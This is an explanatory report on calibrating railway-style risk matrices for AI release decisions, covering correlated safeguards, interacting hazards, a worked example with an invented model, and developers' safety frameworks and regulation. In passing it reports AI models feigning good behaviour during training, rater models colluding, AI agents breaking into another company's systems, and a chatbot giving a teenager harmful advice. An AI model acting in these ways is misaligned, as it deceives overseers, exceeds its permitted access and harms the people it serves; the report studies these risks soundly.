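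A railway company can calibrate its whole matrix in the same way. Fang, Pasquier and Khattra (2023), in *The Risk Matrix in Railway*, propose a method for aligning the matrix with the organisation's overall safety targets. They warn that without this alignment, the matrix will probably not be effective in meeting them. Suppose a company wants no more than two deaths a year from 400 hazards, and an accident from any of them would kill one person. If the hazards share the limit equally, each can cause one accident every 200 years. If the company then identifies another 400 such hazards, it has to tighten the limit to one accident every 400 years, or the permitted total rises to four deaths a year (own example). Two companies of different sizes would need different limits for the same reason.

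Jovicic considers an overall risk criterion for the whole railway currently impossible. Railways can manage without one partly because accidents are frequent enough to count. If hundreds of individually acceptable hazards added up to too much risk, the yearly statistics would eventually show it. Nobody can check the total risk of the gravest AI harms this way, because a single event could be the catastrophe the limit was meant to prevent.

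### Barriers that fail together

Adding failure probabilities never understates the chance that at least one of the failures occurs, whether or not the failures are related. Multiplying them, as analysts do whenever they give credit for several barriers, can understate the chance that all the barriers fail.

In Braband's scoring system, a barrier worth 4 points lets one accident in 100 through, and a barrier worth 2 points lets one in ten through. If the two barriers are independent, together they score 6 points and cut the risk 1,000-fold. If they aren't, the analyst subtracts points from the barrier entered second, based on its score and how strongly it depends on the others.

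Braband defines five classes of dependence. Independent barriers have no common cause of failure. Low dependence applies, for example, to tasks done by different people in different places and situations. Barriers with medium dependence share one cause of failure, and those with high dependence share more than one. Completely dependent barriers share several, and the second barrier gets no credit. The table shows these deductions applied to the two barriers (own calculation).

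| Dependence | Risk reduction, stronger barrier entered first | Risk reduction, weaker barrier entered first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Low | 1,000-fold | 316-fold |
| Medium | 316-fold | 100-fold |
| High | 316-fold | 32-fold |
| Complete | 100-fold | 10-fold |

The order in which analysts enter the barriers can change the result by a factor of ten, and Braband gives no rule for it. Entering the stronger barrier first makes more sense. That barrier alone stops 99 accidents in 100, so the reduction with a second barrier must be at least 100-fold, but the last two figures in the right-hand column are lower. Those figures err on the side of caution, but two analysts who agree about everything except the order could set requirements a whole safety integrity level apart.

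Deductions of this kind are a shortcut. The fuller method is common-cause analysis, in which engineers look for anything that could disable several parts at once, such as a shared power supply, a flood or the same mistake by a maintenance crew. They enter what they find in a fault tree. At an AND gate, all the failures below must happen, so they multiply the probabilities if the failures are independent. At an OR gate, any one failure is enough, so they add the probabilities if the failures are rare. They can then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident. A shared cause that defeats every barrier appears as a cut set with one member.

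Jovicic's guide includes a fault tree for a hot box detector, a device on a train that warns of an overheating axle bearing. It compares a single detector with a pair, adds common-cause requirements for the pair, and considers tests every 300 or 3,600 hours. Suppose, with invented figures, that each detector in a pair fails unnoticed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the failures are independent, the rate of losing both is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with tests every 3,600 hours and 3 × 10⁻⁸ with tests every 300 hours. But if 5% of failures disable both detectors, perhaps because they share a cable, this adds 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour (own calculation). More frequent tests would shorten the time without protection, but they wouldn't make these shared failures less frequent.

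### AI safeguards with a shared weakness

AI developers also use several layers of protection because no single safeguard is reliable enough. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows that the benefit of adding layers depends heavily on whether they fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail with a probability of 0.1, the probability that all ten fail together is 10⁻¹⁰ when they are independent and 0.1 when they are perfectly correlated. Even slight dependence removes most of the benefit. If there is a 1% chance of a weakness that defeats all ten, they fail together at least 1% of the time, which is 100 million times the rate for independent safeguards (own calculation).

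Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely against seven conditions in which such techniques might fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
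- The model learns early in training to feign good behaviour.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour elsewhere.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

Under Braband's definitions, barriers with several common causes of failure are completely dependent. In our application of those definitions, an analyst who gave points for one of these techniques would give none for the other two.

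Using one AI model to rate another's answers can be a weaker safeguard when developers build both from the same starting point. This saves effort, but the two may share blind spots, and Dung and Mai add that they might collude. Like two detectors on the same cable, both models could fail together, so the second adds less protection than an independent inspector would.

Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by argument, without measuring how often techniques fail together, and they call the analysis exploratory. They left out monitoring and safety testing, which could be more independent of training. Some combinations look better in their analysis. Two techniques share only one of the seven weaknesses in their table: having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and directly adjusting a model's internal representations. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a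 leading general-purpose model.

Another railway rule, from Jovicic, is that the railway must reach the required safety level even when a barrier that is only sometimes present is absent. A filter on a developer's servers is absent when somebody runs a stolen copy of the model elsewhere. An analyst following this rule could count the filter as protection against misuse through the developer's own service, but not against misuse of a stolen copy.

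### When two hazards cause more harm together

So far, the difficulty has been how often things go wrong. Hazards can also interact by making each other's consequences worse. Suppose one hazard is a cyberattack that disables a city's emergency phone lines, and the other is a toxic gas leak. Each has a probability of 0.01 and would kill ten people. If both happen at once, nobody can organise an evacuation and 10,000 people die. The expected number of deaths is

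E = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₁₂(h₁₂ − h₁ − h₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two hazards, h₁ and h₂ are the deaths each causes alone, p₁₂ is the probability that both happen, and h₁₂ is the number of deaths if they do. A matrix would record only the first two terms, which come to 0.2 deaths. The last term is the interaction (own example and calculations).

| How the hazards are related | Probability of both | Expected deaths |
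| --- | --- | --- |
| Never happen together | 0 | 0.2 |
| Independent | 0.0001 | 1.2 |
| Half the occurrences of each coincide | 0.005 | 50 |
| Always happen together | 0.01 | 100 |

Even if the hazards are independent, the true figure is six times the simple sum. If a shared cause triggers both with a probability of 0.005, the true figure is 250 times the sum. An attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible is such a cause, because they would have a reason to cut the phone lines just before releasing the gas.

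If the combined accident killed only 20 people, the interaction term would be zero and the expected total would stay at 0.2, however closely the two hazards were linked. Dependence changes the average only when the combined harm differs from the sum of the separate harms. It can still change how bad the worst years are, which matters when many organisations use the same model.

Suppose 100 hospitals use copies of one model to check prescriptions, and each has a 1% chance a year of a faulty check that kills one patient. The expected number of deaths is one a year, whether the faults are independent or all happen at once. But in the worst 5% of years, the average number of deaths is 3.4 if the faults are independent and 20 if they all happen at once (own calculations). The failures could also interact, because one hospital that stops using the model can borrow pharmacists from its neighbours,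 but if all 100 stop on the same day, none has any to spare.

Harm can also build up over many uses that each look minor. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Chat records show that ChatGPT gave harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times over several months and many separate chats. They point out that developers usually evaluate safeguards on short interactions. A matrix entry for "one harmful reply" would not describe this hazard well, because the effect of a reply may depend on the hundreds before it.

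For capability thresholds, the most relevant interaction is between two abilities of the same model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that the risk from one capability may be below the level of concern until the model also has another. For example, an attacker may need both to break into a computer system and to write malicious code that works there. Suppose, as this report's own example, that an unaided attacker manages each step 10% of the time, and so succeeds at both 1% of the time. A model that raises the success rate of one step to 90% raises overall success to 9%, and a model that does this for both steps raises it to 81%. A developer who tested each ability separately, assuming the other step stayed at 10%, would find a ninefold increase each time and miss the 81-fold increase from the two together.

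In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) criticise capability thresholds for ignoring such interactions. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, each with four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. In seven of the nine, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk, and no single factor explained most of the increases. Because the factors multiply, an AI system that doubled all four would increase expected damage 16-fold (own calculation).

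### Modelling the connections

Engineers already have tools for hazards that depend on one another. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain how to adapt several of them to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They reject simply adding up the failure probabilities of individual parts, arguing that safety is a property of the whole system. The sum is still a valid upper limit on the chance that at least one part fails, but it can be far too low as an estimate of harm.

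An event tree maps what could happen after a starting event. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a company releases a model that can create convincing phishing schemes, without sufficient safeguards. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attacks, and whether the attacks compromise critical infrastructure. Each probability is conditional on the earlier branches, so the analyst estimates how often defences fail against attacks that use this model, not how often they fail in general.

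The AI risk matrix proposed by Wisakanto and colleagues uses a similar chain. Its likelihood is the chance that a capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, times the chance that the misuse causes harm. The formula accounts for dependence along a single path but has no term for a second hazard on another path, although Wisakanto and colleagues also ask assessors to consider how risks accumulate and correlate.

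Bayesian networks can connect the paths. These diagrams use arrows to link each event to the conditions that affect its probability, so a shared cause has arrows to everything it influences. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled. Skilled attackers succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, and the rest succeed 10% of the time. On average, each step succeeds 18% of the time, and multiplying the averages gives a 3.2% chance of succeeding at both. The correct figure is 9%, because half of the attackers who succeed at the first step are skilled, compared with one in ten overall (own calculation).

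When analysts know that risks move together but can't say why, they can use a copula, a mathematical function that joins separate probability distributions into a combined one. For the phone lines and the gas leak, it would turn the two probabilities of 0.01 into a probability that both happen. That probability is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 if the events are independent, and 0.01 if they have the strongest possible dependence. Where the result falls in this range depends on the copula, so the analyst still has to choose one that fits the evidence.

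*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies copulas and Markov chains to a delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. A Markov chain gives the probability of moving from one state to another, such as from normal operation to a minor failure. Replacing people with AI might make minor failures rarer but add a small chance of going straight from normal operation to a major one. Because data on AI failures are scarce, Perrier suggests starting with data from comparable machines and updating them as experience accumulates. This is reasonable for a warehouse robot but less convincing for a frontier model, because no comparable machine has millions of users and the same flaw in every copy.

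The more connections a model includes, the more numbers people must supply. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs up to 1,024 conditional probabilities (own calculation). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* therefore uses a simplified Bayesian network. It includes shared causes such as an attacker's skill, but omits copulas and the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

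That omission can make the estimate too low. Suppose it is equally likely that 100 groups attack with a 1% success rate or that 1,000 groups attack with a 10% success rate. The expected number of successful attacks is about 50, but multiplying the average number of groups by the average success rate gives only 30 (own calculation). The methodology also probably underestimates total risk where a few extreme events cause most of the harm. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers from their nine models yet. For now, the models are more useful for finding shared causes and dangerous combinations than for showing that total risk is below a limit.

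### What calibration loses and what scenarios restore

Calibration gives each hazard a limit that depends only on its own severity. With an exponent of 1, every hazard at its limit contributes the same expected number of deaths, C, so n hazards within their limits contribute at most n × C. A designer who wants a lower total can reduce C. This works only if harm is additive, meaning that the system's total harm is the sum of amounts that each depend on one hazard.

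When hazards interact, their total expected harm is not the sum of their separate expected harms. In the example of the phone lines and the gas leak, the matrix contains the same two entries whether the expected total is 0.2 deaths or 100. Lowering C or raising the exponent wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the matrix contains neither the probability that both hazards occur nor the harm they do together. A designer could make the limits strict enough to cover the worst case, but would then have to reject many pairs of hazards that don't interact.

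Plain addition of risks and dependent barriers are less serious problems. A designer can correct for addition by dividing an overall target among the hazards. Dependent barriers change the frequency of a single hazard, and an analyst who finds the common cause can correct that frequency before entering it in the matrix.

Expected deaths add up correctly if the analyst scores mutually exclusive scenarios instead of single hazards. For two hazards, there would be three rows: only the first happens, only the second happens, or both happen. Suppose the limit for each row is 0.5 expected deaths. The phone lines and the gas leak contribute 0.1 each as single hazards, so they pass. The row where both happen contributes 1 expected death if the hazards are independent and 50 if the joint probability is 0.005, so it fails either way (own calculation).

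Assessing combinations of hazards takes a lot of work, because ten hazards have 1,023 combinations and 20 have more than a million. Considering only pairs reduces these to 45 and 190, but leaves out any disaster that requires three hazards to occur together. It would be more practical to start from shared causes, such as a stolen model or a technique that defeats every filter, and list the hazards each could set off. This would still miss causes that nobody has thought of, and assessors would have to estimate the joint probabilities with little data.

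Scenarios can also be split as easily as hazards. An analyst could divide the row with 50 expected deaths into 200 versions, set in different cities and months, each with 0.25 expected deaths and so under the limit (own calculation). A matrix of scenarios therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each row. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests something close to target apportionment, in which the developer works out what share of the wider risk a scenario represents and scales the overall threshold to match. A scenario that represents a tenth of all cyber risk would be allowed only a tenth of the cyber risk limit.

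AI developers mostly have no such total to divide. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks judge risks individually, and that the criteria for accepting them in aggregate "are often absent or left implicit". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the frameworks also define their risk tiers and thresholds differently, so nobody could simply add up the results across companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance, because its framework refers to "severe harm" and "acceptable" risk without defining them. Such a framework lacks the numbers needed to set a total limit.

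Aggregation would be hard even with better frameworks. The risks include deaths, financial losses, discrimination and loss of trust, and adding them up requires deciding how much of one equals how much of another. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. A rule that judges only the total, like the railways' GAMAB, lets a developer offset a higher risk in one place with a reduction elsewhere. Such trades are sensible when harms simply add together, but they can be serious mistakes when hazards interact. If the joint probability is 0.005, eliminating the gas leak prevents 50 expected deaths, although its value in the matrix is only 0.1. A developer who left the leak in place and eliminated an unrelated hazard worth 0.2 would appear to have made the safer choice (own calculation).

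## Deciding on a release with a matrix

### What stops a release now

A developer that adopted a risk matrix would have to fit it into its existing release procedure, which usually starts from capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and OpenAI cannot release it without adequate safeguards. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board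 committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026, when it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models, prompted partly by its AI agents breaking into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

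The trigger worked as a cautious engineer would want, because OpenAI acted on a capability it could not rule out, without waiting for proof. The decision to go ahead is harder to check. OpenAI wrote the standard, applied it and declared it met within 25 days. In tests designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, up from 59% for an earlier model. It therefore failed to refuse about one request in twelve (own calculation), though filters and monitoring might have stopped these later. *Path to Astra* gives no target to compare with the 91.5%.

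*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 developers' frameworks. Nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Some of the frameworks have since changed. Meta had promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. The current version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaces "stop development" with "develop with mitigations". The condition for continuing is much the same, since safeguards must bring the risk down to "moderate". The trigger now covers more cases. But the two officers who assign a model's risk level, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, also decide on its release.

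Anthropic has moved further from fixed halts. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the policy's rewrite, concedes that earlier versions seemed to promise a unilateral pause, and defends dropping that apparent promise. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July relies on risk reports with provisions for external review.

None of these procedures is a matrix, because none has a separate axis for likelihood. OpenAI uses two thresholds, Meta three levels and Microsoft four, mainly to grade what a model could do.

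### A score from 1 to 64

NVIDIA, best known for its AI chips, comes closer. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how the company scores each hazard:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency scores 1 to 4. Each of the other four ratings scores 0.5, 1 or 2, so the result runs from 1 to 64. Duration and speed of onset together represent severity, so the score doesn't include the number of victims.

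Suppose an AI assistant often deletes a user's photos, permanently and instantly, in plain sight but at random moments. It scores 4 × (2 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) = 40. An engineered epidemic might be very unlikely, permanent, gradual, hidden and random, and score 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 2) = 10. The lost photos would then rank as four times the risk of the epidemic (own example).

The score also has the usual flaw of multiplied ranks, which is that renumbering the classes can change the relative order of the risks. The flaw remains even if engineers follow Simkin and colleagues, who say that the exact figure for a single risk offers little insight and recommend comparing relative levels across models and types of risk. Their template also gives disinformation a score of 49, which the formula cannot produce because no possible score lies between 48 and 64 (own calculation).

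The flaw does limited damage because a separate category, not the score, determines who may approve a release. The category runs from 1 to 5 and is based on a model's use, abilities and autonomy. A frontier model falls in category 5 and needs approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. A category 4 model needs approval only from the head of the business unit. METR found no condition in NVIDIA's framework for halting a release, so even a score of 64 would not automatically block one. The score may be useful as a rough guide to where engineers should look first, but it would need to count victims and add points as Braband's method does before it could serve as a release criterion.

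### Eight steps from railway practice

The following procedure adapts the European railway method and Braband's matrix to a model release (own proposal).

1. **Define the system and its use.** The developer states the model version, its tools and safeguards, who will have access and how much they will use it. If anyone can download the model, users can remove the safeguards, so the developer must assess it without them.
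2. **List the hazards.** A standard list at one level of detail prevents splitting. It could start from the areas on which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) sees consensus emerging: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Ordinary accidents and combinations with a shared cause need rows too.
3. **Assign severity.** A hazard gets one row for each severity class it could reach.
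4. **Derive the tolerable rate.** The developer fixes the anchor point, the exponent and each hazard's share of the total in writing before testing starts, so that nobody can fit the limit to the result.
5. **Credit barriers.** Only barriers that somebody controls and monitors earn points, with deductions for shared weaknesses.
6. **Compare with the evidence.** The table marks which figures are counts and which are judgements. A row passes only if the whole range of the estimate lies within the limit.
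7. **Have an independent body assess it.** The assessors examine the method and the results, with access to the model, and the developer answers their objections in writing.
8. **Record the conditions of use.** Every assumption that earned credit becomes a condition. If one stops being true, the acceptance lapses.

NVIDIA's framework already includes a version of the last step. A team can lower a model's category by testing it under defined conditions and then using technical controls to restrict it to those conditions.

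### One model under two calibrations

Take an invented model, Tern, which would write prescriptions and maintain software for hospitals and industrial firms. The developer wants to offer it through its own servers for a year, and expects it to write 3 million prescriptions. Tests have shown that Tern cannot help anyone make a pathogen. Three hazards remain:

- Tern prescribes a dangerous dose, which kills one patient.
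- Tern sends the same faulty update to many hospitals, and 100 patients die.
- Criminals use Tern to defeat a chemical plant's control software, and escaping gas kills 10,000 people.

To keep the example short, each hazard can reach only one severity class.

The anchor point comes from the upper British limit for dangerous goods, which is 10⁻⁴ a year for accidents with 1,000 deaths, or about 1.2 × 10⁻² when scaled to the world's population. An invented regulator allots Tern a quarter of that, split equally among its three hazards, so each hazard has a limit of 10⁻³ a year at 1,000 deaths. Both calibrations go through this point, one with a risk aversion exponent (α) of 1 and the other with the exponent of 2 from the Dutch criterion for chemical plants. The limit for an accident with S deaths is 10⁻³ × (1,000/S)^α a year.

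Barriers then relax the limits. Pharmacists check every prescription and catch 99% of dangerous doses, which counts for 4 points, or a factor of 100. Hospitals install updates in stages, which stops 90% of faulty updates and counts for 2 points, or a factor of 10. Mechanical relief valves, which no software controls, would prevent 90% of gas releases and also count for 2 points.

The figure for doses comes from a trial in which Tern wrote 300,000 prescriptions without a dangerous error. If the trial was representative, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, or 30 a year at the planned volume. The other two figures are expert judgements, each uncertain by a factor of two either way.

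| | Wrong dose | Faulty update | Plant attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity class | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Deaths | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Tolerable accidents a year, α = 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Tolerable accidents a year, α = 2 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Barrier points | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Tolerable hazards a year, α = 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| Tolerable hazards a year, α = 2 | 100,000 | 1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Estimated hazards a year | 30 | 0.03 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
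| Verdict, α = 1 | pass | pass | pass |
| Verdict, α = 2 | pass | pass | fail |

The developer may release Tern if the exponent is 1 but must withhold it if the exponent is 2, because the plant attack is then three times as frequent as the limit allows. All three hazards cause the same expected harm, 0.3 deaths a year, and their results differ only because an exponent of 2 gives extra weight to large accidents.

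The table also shows a fault in the second calibration. It would allow 1,000 deaths a year from wrong doses, which no hospital regulator would accept. This happens because a steeper line through an anchor at 1,000 deaths is stricter above that point and more lenient below it. A designer who wants risk aversion should apply the higher exponent only above the anchor, which would leave Tern's verdicts unchanged.

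### What to do with a flipped verdict

A decision-maker should first find out what changed the verdict. Tern's two calibrations share their units, scope, anchor and data, and differ only in how much more weight a death carries in a large accident. The experts' range for the plant attack, 1.5 to 6 in 10,000 a year, lies entirely below one limit and entirely above the other, so more testing would be unlikely to settle the matter. Real estimates are rarely so precise. If the range were a factor of ten either way, it would include both limits, and neither calibration would give a verdict.

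Averaging the two limits would be a mistake, because the release would then depend on a number nobody had defended. Their midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, and Tern would pass by about 5% (own calculation).

It is often better to look for a version of the release that passes under both calibrations. Tern's plant-attack estimate would have to fall at least sixfold for its whole range to pass. Suppose the developer lets only verified firms use Tern on industrial control software, and the experts then lower their estimate tenfold, to 3 × 10⁻⁵ with the same relative uncertainty. Tern then passes under both calibrations, the restriction becomes a condition of use, and hospitals can have the model at once. This works because the calibrations are only a factor of ten apart for this hazard, and it wouldn't work for limits that differ by five orders of magnitude.

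If no such version exists, the developer should hold the release while a public authority chooses the exponent for all developers, not only for Tern. A company that profits from the release should not make that choice, especially after seeing the result. The authority also needs to know how much harm the delay would do. If Tern would prevent 60 deaths a year by catching doctors' mistakes, each month of delay would mean five more deaths, while its hazards would be expected to cause about one death a year (own example).

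The barriers deserve as much scrutiny as the exponent. An assessor might give no points for relief valves, arguing that attackers would pick a plant where the valves were poor. The limits for the plant attack would then fall to 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, and the original release would fail under both calibrations. Engineers could investigate this question by inspecting valves, and it would matter as much as the dispute about values.

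### Where the numbers should enter

This procedure uses a risk limit to decide directly whether to release a model. For now, Koessler and colleagues instead recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. American nuclear regulators also use risk thresholds indirectly, to work out which safety measures are adequate.

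For the attack on a chemical plant, an exponent of 1 gives a limit of one successful attack on the control software in 1,000 years. If ten groups tried each year, each could have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Experts could judge what score on a simulated attack corresponds to that chance, and the developer could adopt that score as its capability threshold (own example). Testers could then check each new model against that threshold without estimating any probabilities.

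Koessler and colleagues argue that stating a risk limit in advance prevents motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable and helps a company spend its safety budget consistently. The company can also change its safety measures while keeping the limit, which avoids locking them in too early. But AI risk estimates are unreliable, and a firm limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve.

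An independent assessor only partly addresses the worry about low estimates, because there may be no outside evidence to challenge a judgement about rare attacks. How a limit is used should depend on the type of evidence. Developers can use a limit to decide directly on hazards they can count, such as Tern's wrong doses. For the plant attack, it is better to use the limit to set the capability threshold and to show how much the safeguards must achieve.

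Defenders of capability thresholds can say that these thresholds rely on what testers can measure. METR quotes Microsoft as saying that qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while risk assessment is still developing. Astra supports this view, because OpenAI could act within days without agreeing on a probability. But a capability threshold is much more useful for deciding when to stop than when to resume. Deciding that safeguards are sufficient means judging the remaining risk, and somebody has to say how much may remain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores every developer below 25% for defining its risk tolerance.

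Advocates of safety cases would replace the matrix with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. For frontier AI, a safety case usually claims that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Google DeepMind's framework, in the version METR compared, allows a model that has reached a capability threshold to be released externally only after an internal body has found its safety case adequate.

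Railways use both safety cases and risk matrices. A safety case can include evidence that doesn't fit naturally in a matrix, such as an examination of a model's internal workings. The claim that Tern cannot help make a pathogen belongs in a safety case. But the argument still has to conclude that the risk is acceptable, and Google DeepMind's test is that the increase in the likelihood of severe harm has fallen to "an acceptable level". A calibrated matrix can define that level, and the safety case can then give reasons to believe the estimates.

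### Importing engineering practice

Using a risk matrix for release decisions assumes that methods from older industries suit AI. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that adopting the safety practices common in other engineering fields would be enough, and called rejecting them wholesale "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. In 2022, Achiam pictured hundreds of pages specifying behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each area of use. A calibrated matrix would be one way to derive those tolerances.

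Steven Byrnes (2026) quotes both statements and replies to them in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He previously worked as a physicist at a firm whose engineers built equipment that had to work the first time. Those engineers knew exactly what each device should do and in what environment. They understood it well enough to predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts, and they designed tests whose measurements could prove the predictions wrong.

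Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for an AGI that founds and runs companies. In 1994, nobody could have told Jeff Bezos how to run a cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist yet, and an AGI would be valuable for the same kind of invention. Byrnes still considers engineering standards relevant. An instrument on the Parker Solar Probe had to work on its first visit to the Sun's corona, and an AGI that could seize power irreversibly would also have to behave well the first time. Byrnes considers the engineers' practices the bare minimum for such a task. He says nobody knows how to apply them to AGI, and he blames the companies racing to build it.

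One objection is that developers need to specify only what an AI must not do. Byrnes answers that a capable AI told to obey the letter of a list would find loopholes, while one that reliably obeyed its spirit would need only the rule not to do bad things. A reader of the essay points to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose methods specify unwanted outcomes and the system states that could lead to them. A hazard list works similarly and doesn't require describing correct behaviour in every situation, so the matrix is less vulnerable to Byrnes's argument than Achiam's hundreds of pages. The developer still has to show that the hazards are rare.

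Another reader suggests starting with narrow tasks, such as making a model resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compares this to a car tested only on a warm, dry indoor track. The car may be 99.99% reliable there but useless at high speed in cold rain. Improving AI gradually doesn't remove the problem either. If a large bomb might ignite the atmosphere, exploding a bomb a tenth as powerful doesn't show that the large one is safe.

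A third reader observes that companies already govern current chatbots with long and growing specifications. Achiam's approach is therefore of some use for today's products, while Byrnes is more convincing about systems that would act for years in situations nobody had foreseen. The release procedure separates these two kinds of system at its first step. The developer can define Tern's use and restrict the model to it. A developer that cannot define what an autonomous agent will do, or where, cannot complete the later steps, and on railway principles it has not shown that the risk is acceptable.

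### Who can say no

It is often unclear who inside an AI company could enforce that answer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major actions such as pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Seven of the 12 developers score zero for involving internal auditors. Accounts can also conflict about who does the assessing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

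Of the companies discussed here, Anthropic has gone furthest towards outside checks. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomed the new risk reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* but noted that they still relied largely on self-reporting. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, the power to request an external review of these reports and approve the reviewers, but this falls short of a veto.

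A railway's independent assessors don't have a veto either, since the proposer may disagree with them in writing. Public authorities hold the veto, because under the EU's 2016 Interoperability Directive a train can't go on the market until the European Union Agency for Railways or a national safety authority authorises it.

Under European AI law, a developer needs no comparable approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The European Commission, whose AI Office supervises these models, can step in afterwards, but it has to notice a problem and act, while a railway authority can simply withhold its signature. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine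 providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026). Under the Code of Practice, signatories are also expected to define risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

American law is weaker still. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking it, but a developer can comply with a vague framework without doing much. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Dario Amodei, November 2026) proposes going further at the federal level, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The worry is that established companies can afford to comply with rules that keep new ones out. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this by limiting the duties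 to frontier developers.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is more cautious. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require evaluators to have a licence.

The two systems would treat Tern's flipped verdict differently. A railway-style authority could refuse authorisation until the developer had shown that the plant attack was rare enough, whichever exponent the authority had chosen. Under the draft bill, the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophe. A 1 in 3,000 chance per year of an attack defeating a plant's control software would be unlikely to qualify, so the developer could release Tern while the exponent was still in dispute.
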